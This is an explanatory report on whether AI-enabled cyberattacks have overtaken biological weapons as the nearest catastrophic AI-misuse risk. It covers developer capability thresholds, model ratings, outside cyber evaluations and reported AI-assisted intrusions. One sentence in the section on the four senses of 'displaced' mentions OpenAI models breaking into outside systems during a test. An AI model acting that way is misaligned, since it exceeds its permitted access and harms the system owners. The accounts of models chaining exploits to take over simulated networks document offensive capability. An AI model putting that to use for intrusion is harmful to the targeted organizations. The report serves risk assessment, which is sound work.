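# Whether AI-enabled cyberattacks have displaced biological weapons as the nearest catastrophic risk from AI misuse

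## What is being compared, and what "displaced" could mean

Catastrophic misuse of AI is the deliberate use of AI by people to cause harm on a very large scale. This excludes accidents and harm that an AI system does without anyone directing it. Developers and governments have focused mainly on two routes to such harm, biological weapons and cyberattacks. From 2023 to 2025, biological weapons were the usual example. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at attacking software, and many officials, developers and analysts began to treat cyberattacks as the more pressing danger. Others disagree. Some of the dispute is about facts concerning software and pathogens, but much of it arises because people use "catastrophic" and "nearest" in different senses.

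### How AI could help an attacker

A cyberattack normally starts from a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. To use it, someone has to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's commands on someone else's machine. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is called a zero-day. With a working exploit, the attacker can explore the network, gain wider permissions, move to other machines and finally steal, encrypt or wipe data.

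Language models can help at each of these stages, but their abilities have improved unevenly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the research organization GovAI, describes the models of late 2025 as strong at finding vulnerabilities and weak at writing exploits. Exploit writing improved dramatically in 2026, with Mythos. The difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them matters because defenders also need to find a flaw before they can fix it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, likewise says that cyber capabilities in general help both attackers and defenders. A test of what a model can do therefore doesn't determine the offense-defense balance, meaning whether the technology helps attackers or defenders more.

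A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer without an operator, and it may reach victims its author never intended. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to building a destructive worm is the need for what they call an elite exploit, which requires no action by the victim, gives high-level control from a distance and works against widely used software. Few people can write one. Halstead and Righetti worry that AI will change that, especially if the AI is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, including by removing its safeguards.

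Cyberattacks happen inside computers, where an AI model can try its own code, see it fail and try again. For biological weapons, a model can supply knowledge, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that it can do so better than a search engine, since the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material and a website cannot answer questions when a procedure goes wrong. Help with troubleshooting most resembles having an expert colleague. A more capable model might also help design an agent more dangerous than any known one. But somebody still has to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, some of which depends on tacit knowledge: skills that are hard to put into words, such as recognizing by eye when a reaction has reached the right point, and steps that experienced people know but protocols omit. How much of an obstacle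 this is remains in dispute.

### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from AI over what that person could do with other tools. A model that only repeats what is in any library provides no uplift, however alarming the subject. In controlled trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. The baseline group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans, and those written with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and contained fewer critical failures. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because a real attacker also needs materials, persistence and laboratory skill.

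OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles its models' most dangerous capabilities, uses a different baseline for biology: the tools available in 2021. The older the baseline, the more uplift the same model will show. Developers also haven't agreed on how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum notes that their policies refer to "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift and leave the rest to judgment. It also asks whether to worry more about a large population of slightly more able novices or a single actor who becomes able to do something enormous. Cyberattacks and biological weapons differ here, because many small intrusions can add up to large financial losses, while one successful attack with a contagious pathogen may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

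A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (someone with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and carry out the whole process of making a threat with no human involved. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, and "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

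OpenAI uses the same labels for biology and cybersecurity, but a model that is Critical in one field is not necessarily as dangerous as a model that is Critical in the other. OpenAI associates the Critical level in biology with millions of deaths. For the Critical level in cybersecurity, it describes catastrophe caused by hacking military or industrial systems and gives no number.

A threshold also marks an ability, and more has to happen before an ability leads to a disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes the hazard (a model with the capability), the event (for example, the release of a biological agent) and the consequence (mass injury and death). Developers' tests measure the hazard. Imminence, or how soon a harm of a given size is likely to occur, also depends on whether anyone is willing and able to bring about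 the event. Severity is how bad the consequence would be in deaths, money and permanence.

Tail risk is the small chance of an outcome far worse than any on record. Expected harm is the sum of every possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely but enormous disaster can add as much to expected harm as a likely, moderate one.

### Where the bar for catastrophe sits

Definitions of catastrophic harm differ in how severe the harm must be. California set a legal threshold in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on frontier AI (text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy laws like California's, adopts figures close to those of SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework sets a far higher bar. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance framework in May,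 it said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts led from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked about harms up to a level it labeled catastrophic, which is higher still.

| Document | Bar in people | Bar in money |
|---|---|---|
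| SB 53, in AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, governance framework | More than 50 dead in one incident | $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion |
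| Chin | Several million dead | No figure |

In each document that gives two figures, meeting either one is sufficient, so the answer depends partly on how high the damage threshold is. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm of 2017 caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm of the same year about $10 billion. Neither needed AI. An attack the size of NotPetya would far exceed a $1 billion threshold, so by that definition a cyber catastrophe has already happened once, and AI need only make it easier to repeat. Halstead and Righetti put the worst plausible versions of the two attacks at around $100 billion, which would only just reach the expert survey's threshold and would fall short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold of hundreds of billions.

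A bar set in deaths, by contrast, favors biological weapons. A cyberattack can kill only by disabling something lives depend on, such as a hospital or a power supply. A pathogen kills directly, and if it is contagious, the toll can keep growing long after the attacker has finished. A severe epidemic would also cost a great deal of money, so it could pass every bar in the table, whereas cyberattacks stop qualifying as the bars rise. A low bar admits a class of cyberattack for which there are recent examples. It also admits some biological attacks, since a local attack with a non-contagious agent could kill more than 50 people.

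The money and casualty columns do not match each other either. Dividing money by casualties gives $20 million per casualty for SB 53, something like $100 million for the Preparedness Framework, and $100,000 for the expert survey. Nobody proposed these ratios as the price of a casualty, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the anchors on their scale may not be equivalent. Still, a respondent who pictured a $100 billion loss would have ticked the same box as one who pictured a million deaths. The survey also puts weapons and cyberattacks in a single category, so it cannot show which of the two its experts feared more.

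SB 53 also sets different conditions for the two risks. A biological risk counts if the model gives expert-level assistance to a person making or releasing a weapon, while a cyberattack counts if the model itself engages in it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." On a plain reading, that clause would not cover a criminal who steered a model step by step through a billion-dollar intrusion. The law's low monetary threshold allows cyberattacks to qualify, but the oversight condition excludes some of the most obvious cases of misuse.

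The Preparedness Framework uses a different kind of test. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if, among other conditions, the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning felt at once or impossible to remedy by any feasible measure. A cyberattack can meet this condition because its harm is immediate, even if the victims later restore everything, and an epidemic can meet it because its harm can't be remedied. Anyone who thinks permanence matters more than speed will think the condition admits cyberattacks too easily. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, commits the company to revising the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the revision to models approaching or reaching thresholds that had been hypothetical when OpenAI drew them up, mostly in 2023.

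### Why biology came first

Large language models are generalists, so it is not obvious why their makers should have singled out biology. Anthropic acknowledged this in its 2025 essay, but noted that every safety framework published by a leading AI company mentioned biological risk. It gave two reasons for its own focus. First, a successful attack would have unusually severe consequences, because a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Second, the material obstacles that had served as a passive defense were shrinking, and AI was now lowering the barriers of knowledge too. Synthetic DNA and RNA had become cheaper, reagent kits had become standard, and ordinary laboratory equipment was easy to buy. Anthropic welcomed one response, stronger synthesis screening, which checks orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

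The company had already acted on this reasoning. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added protections to keep the model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give such help to people with a basic scientific education. It called the step a precaution, placed these risks among "low-probability/high-impact" scenarios, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

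Biological weapons were on the agenda because an attack would be severe and was becoming more plausible. Anthropic did not claim that an attack was close. Evidence that a cyber catastrophe is close can therefore be sound without weakening the original argument for concern about biological weapons.

### Four senses of "displaced"

In its weakest sense, the claim that cyberattacks have displaced biological weapons means only that they get more attention. One sign of this is OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy blueprint wholly about cyber defense. It urges governments to use a "defender's window," a brief period in which AI may give defenders the advantage. But attention tends to follow events, and the blueprint followed an incident in which OpenAI's own models broke into outside systems during a test. Greater concern about cyberattacks does not necessarily mean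 that the danger from biological weapons has fallen.

A stronger claim is that the dangerous capability arrived first in cybersecurity. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model the company had placed at its Critical level, for cybersecurity. This is good evidence about the order in which models crossed OpenAI's thresholds, but weaker evidence about which kind of disaster would come first, because the Critical levels for cybersecurity and biology stand for different amounts of harm, and because someone has to misuse the capability before it does any damage.

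"Displaced" could also mean that the first catastrophe from AI misuse will come from a cyberattack rather than a biological weapon. This is the natural reading of "nearest." The claim can't be judged true or false without a threshold for what counts as a catastrophe. It is easy to believe if the threshold is $1 billion in damage, but harder to believe if it is a million deaths, because no recorded cyberattack has killed anywhere near that many people.

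The most ambitious claim is that the expected harm from cyberattacks is now greater than that from biological weapons. Supporting it requires estimating probability and severity across the whole range of outcomes, including rare, extreme ones, and it can be false even if the first catastrophe is a cyberattack.

There are three main positions on these claims. Some hold that cyberattacks are now the nearest catastrophic misuse risk, because the capability exists and many people would use it. Others reply that biological weapons remain the greater danger, whichever comes first, because a pathogen could kill far more people than any cyberattack has. A third group doubts that cyberattacks count as catastrophic at all, arguing that the damage has limits, that victims can usually rebuild and that defenders have AI too.

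## How developers rated biological and cyber capability in 2025 and 2026

Developers' own ratings can partly test the claim that dangerous capability arrived first in cybersecurity. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran, the dangerous abilities they found and the safeguards they added. OpenAI rated a model at its first serious threshold in biology about seven months before it did so in cybersecurity, but it applied its highest rating first in cybersecurity. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so its ratings cannot show which came first. Google DeepMind's first warning of 2025 was for cybersecurity.

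### What each rating measures

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High rating in biology concerns a model's ability to help novices make known threats, while a High rating in cybersecurity concerns its ability to help attackers work at scale. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

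Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and deploy it. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred people.

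Anthropic also sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 is a much stronger set for models that could give meaningful uplift if anyone could use them without restriction. An ASL describes a model's safeguards rather than how dangerous the model is, so it is not equivalent to OpenAI's High rating.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for biology and cybersecurity, at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Each level has a lower alert threshold. When a model reaches that threshold, DeepMind takes it as a sign that the model may be close to the critical level.

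In the table, a dash marks a domain that the announcement did not concern.

| Date | Model | Biological rating | Cyber rating | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Below the ASL-3 threshold | No formal rating | ASL-2, after a ten-day delay |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Below High | Below High | No High safeguards required |
| Spring 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | — | Reached the alert threshold, not the critical level | More frequent testing |
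| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Anthropic could not rule out the ASL-3 threshold | No formal rating | ASL-3 |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | High | Below High | High safeguards for biology |
| August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | Reached the alert threshold, not the critical level | — | Precautionary mitigations |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High | High, because OpenAI could not rule it out | High safeguards for both |
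| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Short of CB-2 | No formal rating | ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Risk similar to Opus 4.6 | No formal rating | Access for selected partners only |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | CB-1, short of CB-2 | No formal rating | New classifiers on Fable 5, vetted access to Mythos 5 |
| August to September 2026 | Astra (OpenAI) | — | First "cannot rule out" Critical, then Critical | Safeguards during development |
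| Later in 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | CB-1, short of CB-2 | No formal rating | Vetted access |

### The ratings of 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because of a biological trial, then released it with the baseline safeguards. In May, it moved Claude Opus 4 up to ASL-3 as a precaution, again because of biological capability.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 lists several protections, including classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, manual vetting of customers who want an exemption, a bug bounty for people who find ways around the safeguards, and controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also names the attackers that ASL-3 is not meant to stop, including state-sponsored programs that target Anthropic specifically. Those programs are also among the most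 likely to have the money and laboratories to make a weapon.

In April 2025, OpenAI found that o3 and o4-mini were below High in all three of its categories. It warned in June that coming models might reach High in biology. In July, within two months of Anthropic's step, it gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Like Anthropic's step, the rating was a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

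DeepMind's alerts came in the opposite order. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in the spring, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August. Neither model reached a critical level, so these alerts are weak evidence about which danger came first. They suggest that the order depends partly on where each company sets its thresholds.

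By the end of 2025, OpenAI's models were improving fast at hacking exercises. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In this kind of test, the solver has to break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI told Axios that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity.

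### The first High rating in cybersecurity

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, was the first model to be rated High for cyber capability. Some press accounts instead name GPT-5.4, which came out a month later. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a summary of OpenAI's document, describes GPT-5.4 as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. The confusion probably arose because GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model rather than a general-purpose one.

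OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company arrived at the rating. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It tested exploitation with professional capture-the-flag challenges, and end-to-end attacks with Cyber Range, an emulated network in which the model has to complete a whole operation. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications, without giving the model the source code or a description of the flaw.

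GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the threshold on all three evaluations, though the improvement on two of them was small. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges and beat it on CVE-Bench by 90% to 87%. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for a High rating. The new rating makes the improvement look more sudden than it was, because gradual progress had crossed a fixed threshold.

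OpenAI chose the High rating because it could not rule out High capability, but it did not conclude that the model had it. It regards success on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the rating, because the tests are easier than real attacks. The capture-the-flag challenges follow scripted paths. Cyber Range has no defenders who might notice the intruder and respond, and its networks lack the clutter of real ones.

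The same system card gives weaker evidence about biological capability. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology because it had done so for the rest of the GPT-5 series, and the new model scored about the same as earlier ones. The tests are mostly questions about laboratory work. Every model scored below the median PhD scientist (42%) at finding the error in a published protocol, but above the median expert (22.1%) on virology questions that included images. OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals don't hide ability. Nobody made anything in these tests, so a good score on troubleshooting questions doesn't show that a model could help a novice produce a working pathogen.

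### Mythos and Astra

Two models from 2026 provided stronger evidence about cyber capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Largely for that reason, Anthropic decided not to release the model generally, and offered it instead to organizations that maintain important software. The company judged the risk from known biological weapons very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel ones low with substantial uncertainty, much as it had for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

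By June the larger change was in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 placed the new model only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and still put it below CB-2, but called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before. In February the company had judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. It now thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams doing that work and materially raise their chances of success. It also thought the model might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

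Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and frontier biology. In Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles those requests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, starting with those defending critical software, and was preparing a similar scheme for biologists. By then it was restricting cyber and biological capability in much the same way, though its policy set thresholds only for biology. Anthropic gave a later model, Mythos 5.1, the same biological rating, which meant it met the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

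OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High in cybersecurity, but in August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributed the finding to large advances in coding and cybersecurity in the company's internal evaluation. OpenAI had used equally cautious wording about whether GPT-5.3-Codex reached High, the level below Critical. In September, it placed Astra at Critical. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, that level also covers a model that can carry out a complete attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level instruction.

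### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic, the company that did most to raise alarm about cyberattacks in 2026, leaves them out of its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Cyber had never been a full category in the policy. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version, noted that it called for "significant investigation" of cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, found that version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped cyber operations along with radiological and nuclear risks and gave no explanation. They guessed that Anthropic had come to think these risks were unlikely to end in catastrophe.

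On the day that version of the RSP took effect, Anthropic also gave its staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview. Six weeks later, it decided to withhold the model from general release. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that this decision did not stem from the requirements of the RSP, its policy for catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has not published a reason specific to cyberattacks for leaving them off its priority list, but its February risk report lists general criteria. The company prioritizes threats that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and those where AI clearly adds to the danger. It ranks a type of attack lower if past cases have been rare or not very damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It also gives more weight to threats that offer little early warning. Cyberattacks would rank low on this last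 criterion because they are so frequent that a worsening trend would be visible. In the same passage, Anthropic cites its monitoring of AI-enabled cyberattacks as an example of work that continues outside the priority list.

In the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophe" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." It deals with California's SB 53, which has a much lower bar, in a separate compliance document. On this reading, the omission also fits the view that harm from cyberattacks has limits. But the criteria make an exception for cases where AI changes the historical pattern, and Mythos is an obvious candidate.

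The version history on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026) records three updates to the policy between April and May. One revised the threshold for novel biological weapons, but none added a threshold for cyber, and neither did version 3.4 in July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, found no chapter, rating or threshold for offensive cyber. The blogger nonetheless considered cyber the biggest driver of change in the report.

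In June, however, Anthropic (2026) advised governments to place legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. It wanted those developers to test for four risks, including offensive cyber operations and biological weapons.

Anthropic's rivals include cyber in their frameworks. It is one of OpenAI's three tracked categories, and DeepMind has critical capability levels for it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies and found that they tend to concentrate on a few set categories, such as weapons and cyber offense. A model with Mythos's cyber skills would have triggered a formal process at OpenAI, whereas at Anthropic the response depended on a decision by management. That is weak evidence about which company was more careful, since Anthropic did withhold the model.

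### How far the ratings can be compared

OpenAI's High and Critical ratings describe what a model can do before safeguards, while the "low" and "very low" ratings in Anthropic's risk reports describe the risk that remains after them. The same model could therefore be High on OpenAI's scale and low on Anthropic's, even if both companies agreed on the facts.

Developers may also treat similarly capable models differently. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays an argument from skeptics that GPT-5.5 performed on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. If the skeptics are right, part of the alarm in April reflected Anthropic's decision to withhold the model rather than a lead in ability. However, benchmarks may miss some of the difference between the models, as OpenAI's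 caveats about its tests suggest.

The thresholds are also vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, because the companies used terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two developers could therefore apply the same term to the same evidence and reach different ratings.

Comparisons within OpenAI are safer because the company applied one framework throughout. Biology reached High in July 2025 and cybersecurity in February 2026, but cybersecurity reached Critical first, in September 2026. Each label still means different things in the two domains. Biology may have reached High earlier only because helping a novice with known science is an easier test for a language model to meet.

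The evidence is also stronger for cyber capability than for biological capability. OpenAI based its first ratings in both domains on what it could not rule out. Cyber ratings later gained more direct support, because developers can test whether a model breaks into real software on an isolated computer. No developer will let a novice build a pathogen to test whether a model can help. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passed even CB-1. Biological ratings may stay precautionary however capable models become, so the stronger evidence in cybersecurity partly reflects what developers can safely test.

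## The case that cyberattacks are now the nearest catastrophic misuse risk

Those who think cyberattacks are now the nearest catastrophic risk from AI misuse argue that AI models have already found flaws in important software and turned them into working attacks. Such attacks need no laboratory or materials, and many criminals and governments already attack computers routinely. Proponents also argue that models anyone can obtain will probably soon be able to do what one company's best model can do this year. If all of this is right, little would prevent these capabilities from being misused, whereas a biological attack still needs someone who wants to attempt it and can make the weapon.

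By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI could enable cyberattacks and that there were people ready to use it for them. The evidence that frequent attacks would lead to a catastrophic one was weaker.

The capability is recent. In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, hosted a discussion in Washington with about fifty people from industry, universities and government. According to the group's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), participants broadly agreed that AI had helped attackers only incrementally. Criminals still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known flaws because those methods worked. One participant remarked that attackers who were already making plenty of money had no reason to build new tools. Some expected AI to help defenders fix flaws in code, which would push attackers toward deceiving people instead.

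### What Claude Mythos Preview did

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine months later, on April 7, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, many of them critical. Anthropic described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another flaw, in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, was 16 years old. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

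Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor to Mythos Preview, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software. It also reported that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, though this seems to be an estimate of what the model could do, since Anthropic had counted only thousands.

A single flaw is often of limited use. It may let an attacker read a little memory or crash one program, and a serious attack usually combines several flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into the parts of an attack and then join those parts together. They called its skill at writing exploits a primary reason for the model's restricted release. With earlier models, attackers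 still needed a human expert for that work.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could search their own code. Anthropic expected other models to match Mythos Preview soon, possibly controlled by less careful people, and wanted defenders to fix as much as they could first. In October it widened access by inviting security professionals to apply to use its most capable models with fewer of the usual blocks.

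### What outside testers found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is the best check on Anthropic's account. The institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Even in 2024, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

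The AISI also built a simulated company network in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network. The AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, built around "operational technology", the systems that run industrial equipment. The failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery, because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version had completed the industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network in 6 of 10. The industrial result matters more for catastrophic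 risk because a cyberattack that killed many people would probably have to disable physical equipment.

AI cyber capabilities have also improved faster than testers expected. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AISI estimated in November 2025 that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that estimate too. Two models are too few to show whether the trend had sped up or whether this was a single jump.

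The AISI's networks were easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending them, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the testers had given the model network access at the start. The AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself, but could not say with confidence whether it could attack well-defended ones. The World Economic Forum's *Anthropic's Mythos moment* similarly says that simple systems become easier for more people to attack, while attacks on well-secured ones will probably still need an experienced attacker to steer the model.

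Because of this limit, the AISI's tests do not show that a model alone can break into the few well-protected systems on which millions of people depend, such as a power grid or a payment network. But an attacker might also cause a catastrophe by hitting a very large number of poorly protected organizations at once, and the tests are more direct evidence for that.

### Attackers without laboratories

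An AI model can carry out a cyberattack as well as advise on one. AI agents used for intrusions work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run, according to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose assessment Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Someone developing a biological weapon in a laboratory gets few of these advantages from AI.

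A great many people also carry out cyberattacks, far more than try to make biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, though it said the figure is hard to estimate, and named China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sponsors of attacks. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence agency MI5, said that AI was "supercharging" cyber threats and that terrorists were already exploiting the technology.

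Most of these attackers, however, want money or secrets. An extortionist needs a victim who can still pay, and a spy hopes to go unnoticed, so neither has much reason to cause a catastrophe. The number of attackers therefore makes it very likely that AI misuse in cyberattacks will be common, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will attempt a catastrophic attack. Those who see cyberattacks as the nearest catastrophic risk can answer that a single attacker who wants that much destruction, such as a government at war, would be enough, and that a worm may do far more damage than its author intended.

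### The record of attacks so far

Anthropic disclosed two early cases in 2025. In August it reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same tool to try to spy on about thirty organizations, with the AI doing most of the work, and had broken into a small number of them.

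On November 24, 2026, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to Martin's article, the attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals designed to test defenses. They run it on cheap open models or on commercial models bought through illegal resellers. One of these frameworks, Artex, was reportedly used in an October intrusion at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

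The NCSC also stressed that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and that good basic security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier.

Two days after that statement, attackers struck the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. They were still down on November 30, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the attack was AI-enabled (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The department kept paying pensions and benefits, and the government had found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham cited the speed and nature of the activity but did not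 explain what AI had done. Canada's government made a similar statement about its own networks the same day. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* noted that neither government had shown its evidence.

According to published accounts, none of these attacks came close to killing anyone or costing $1 billion. They involved intrusions, thefts, extortion and, in the British case, a disruption that did not stop payments.

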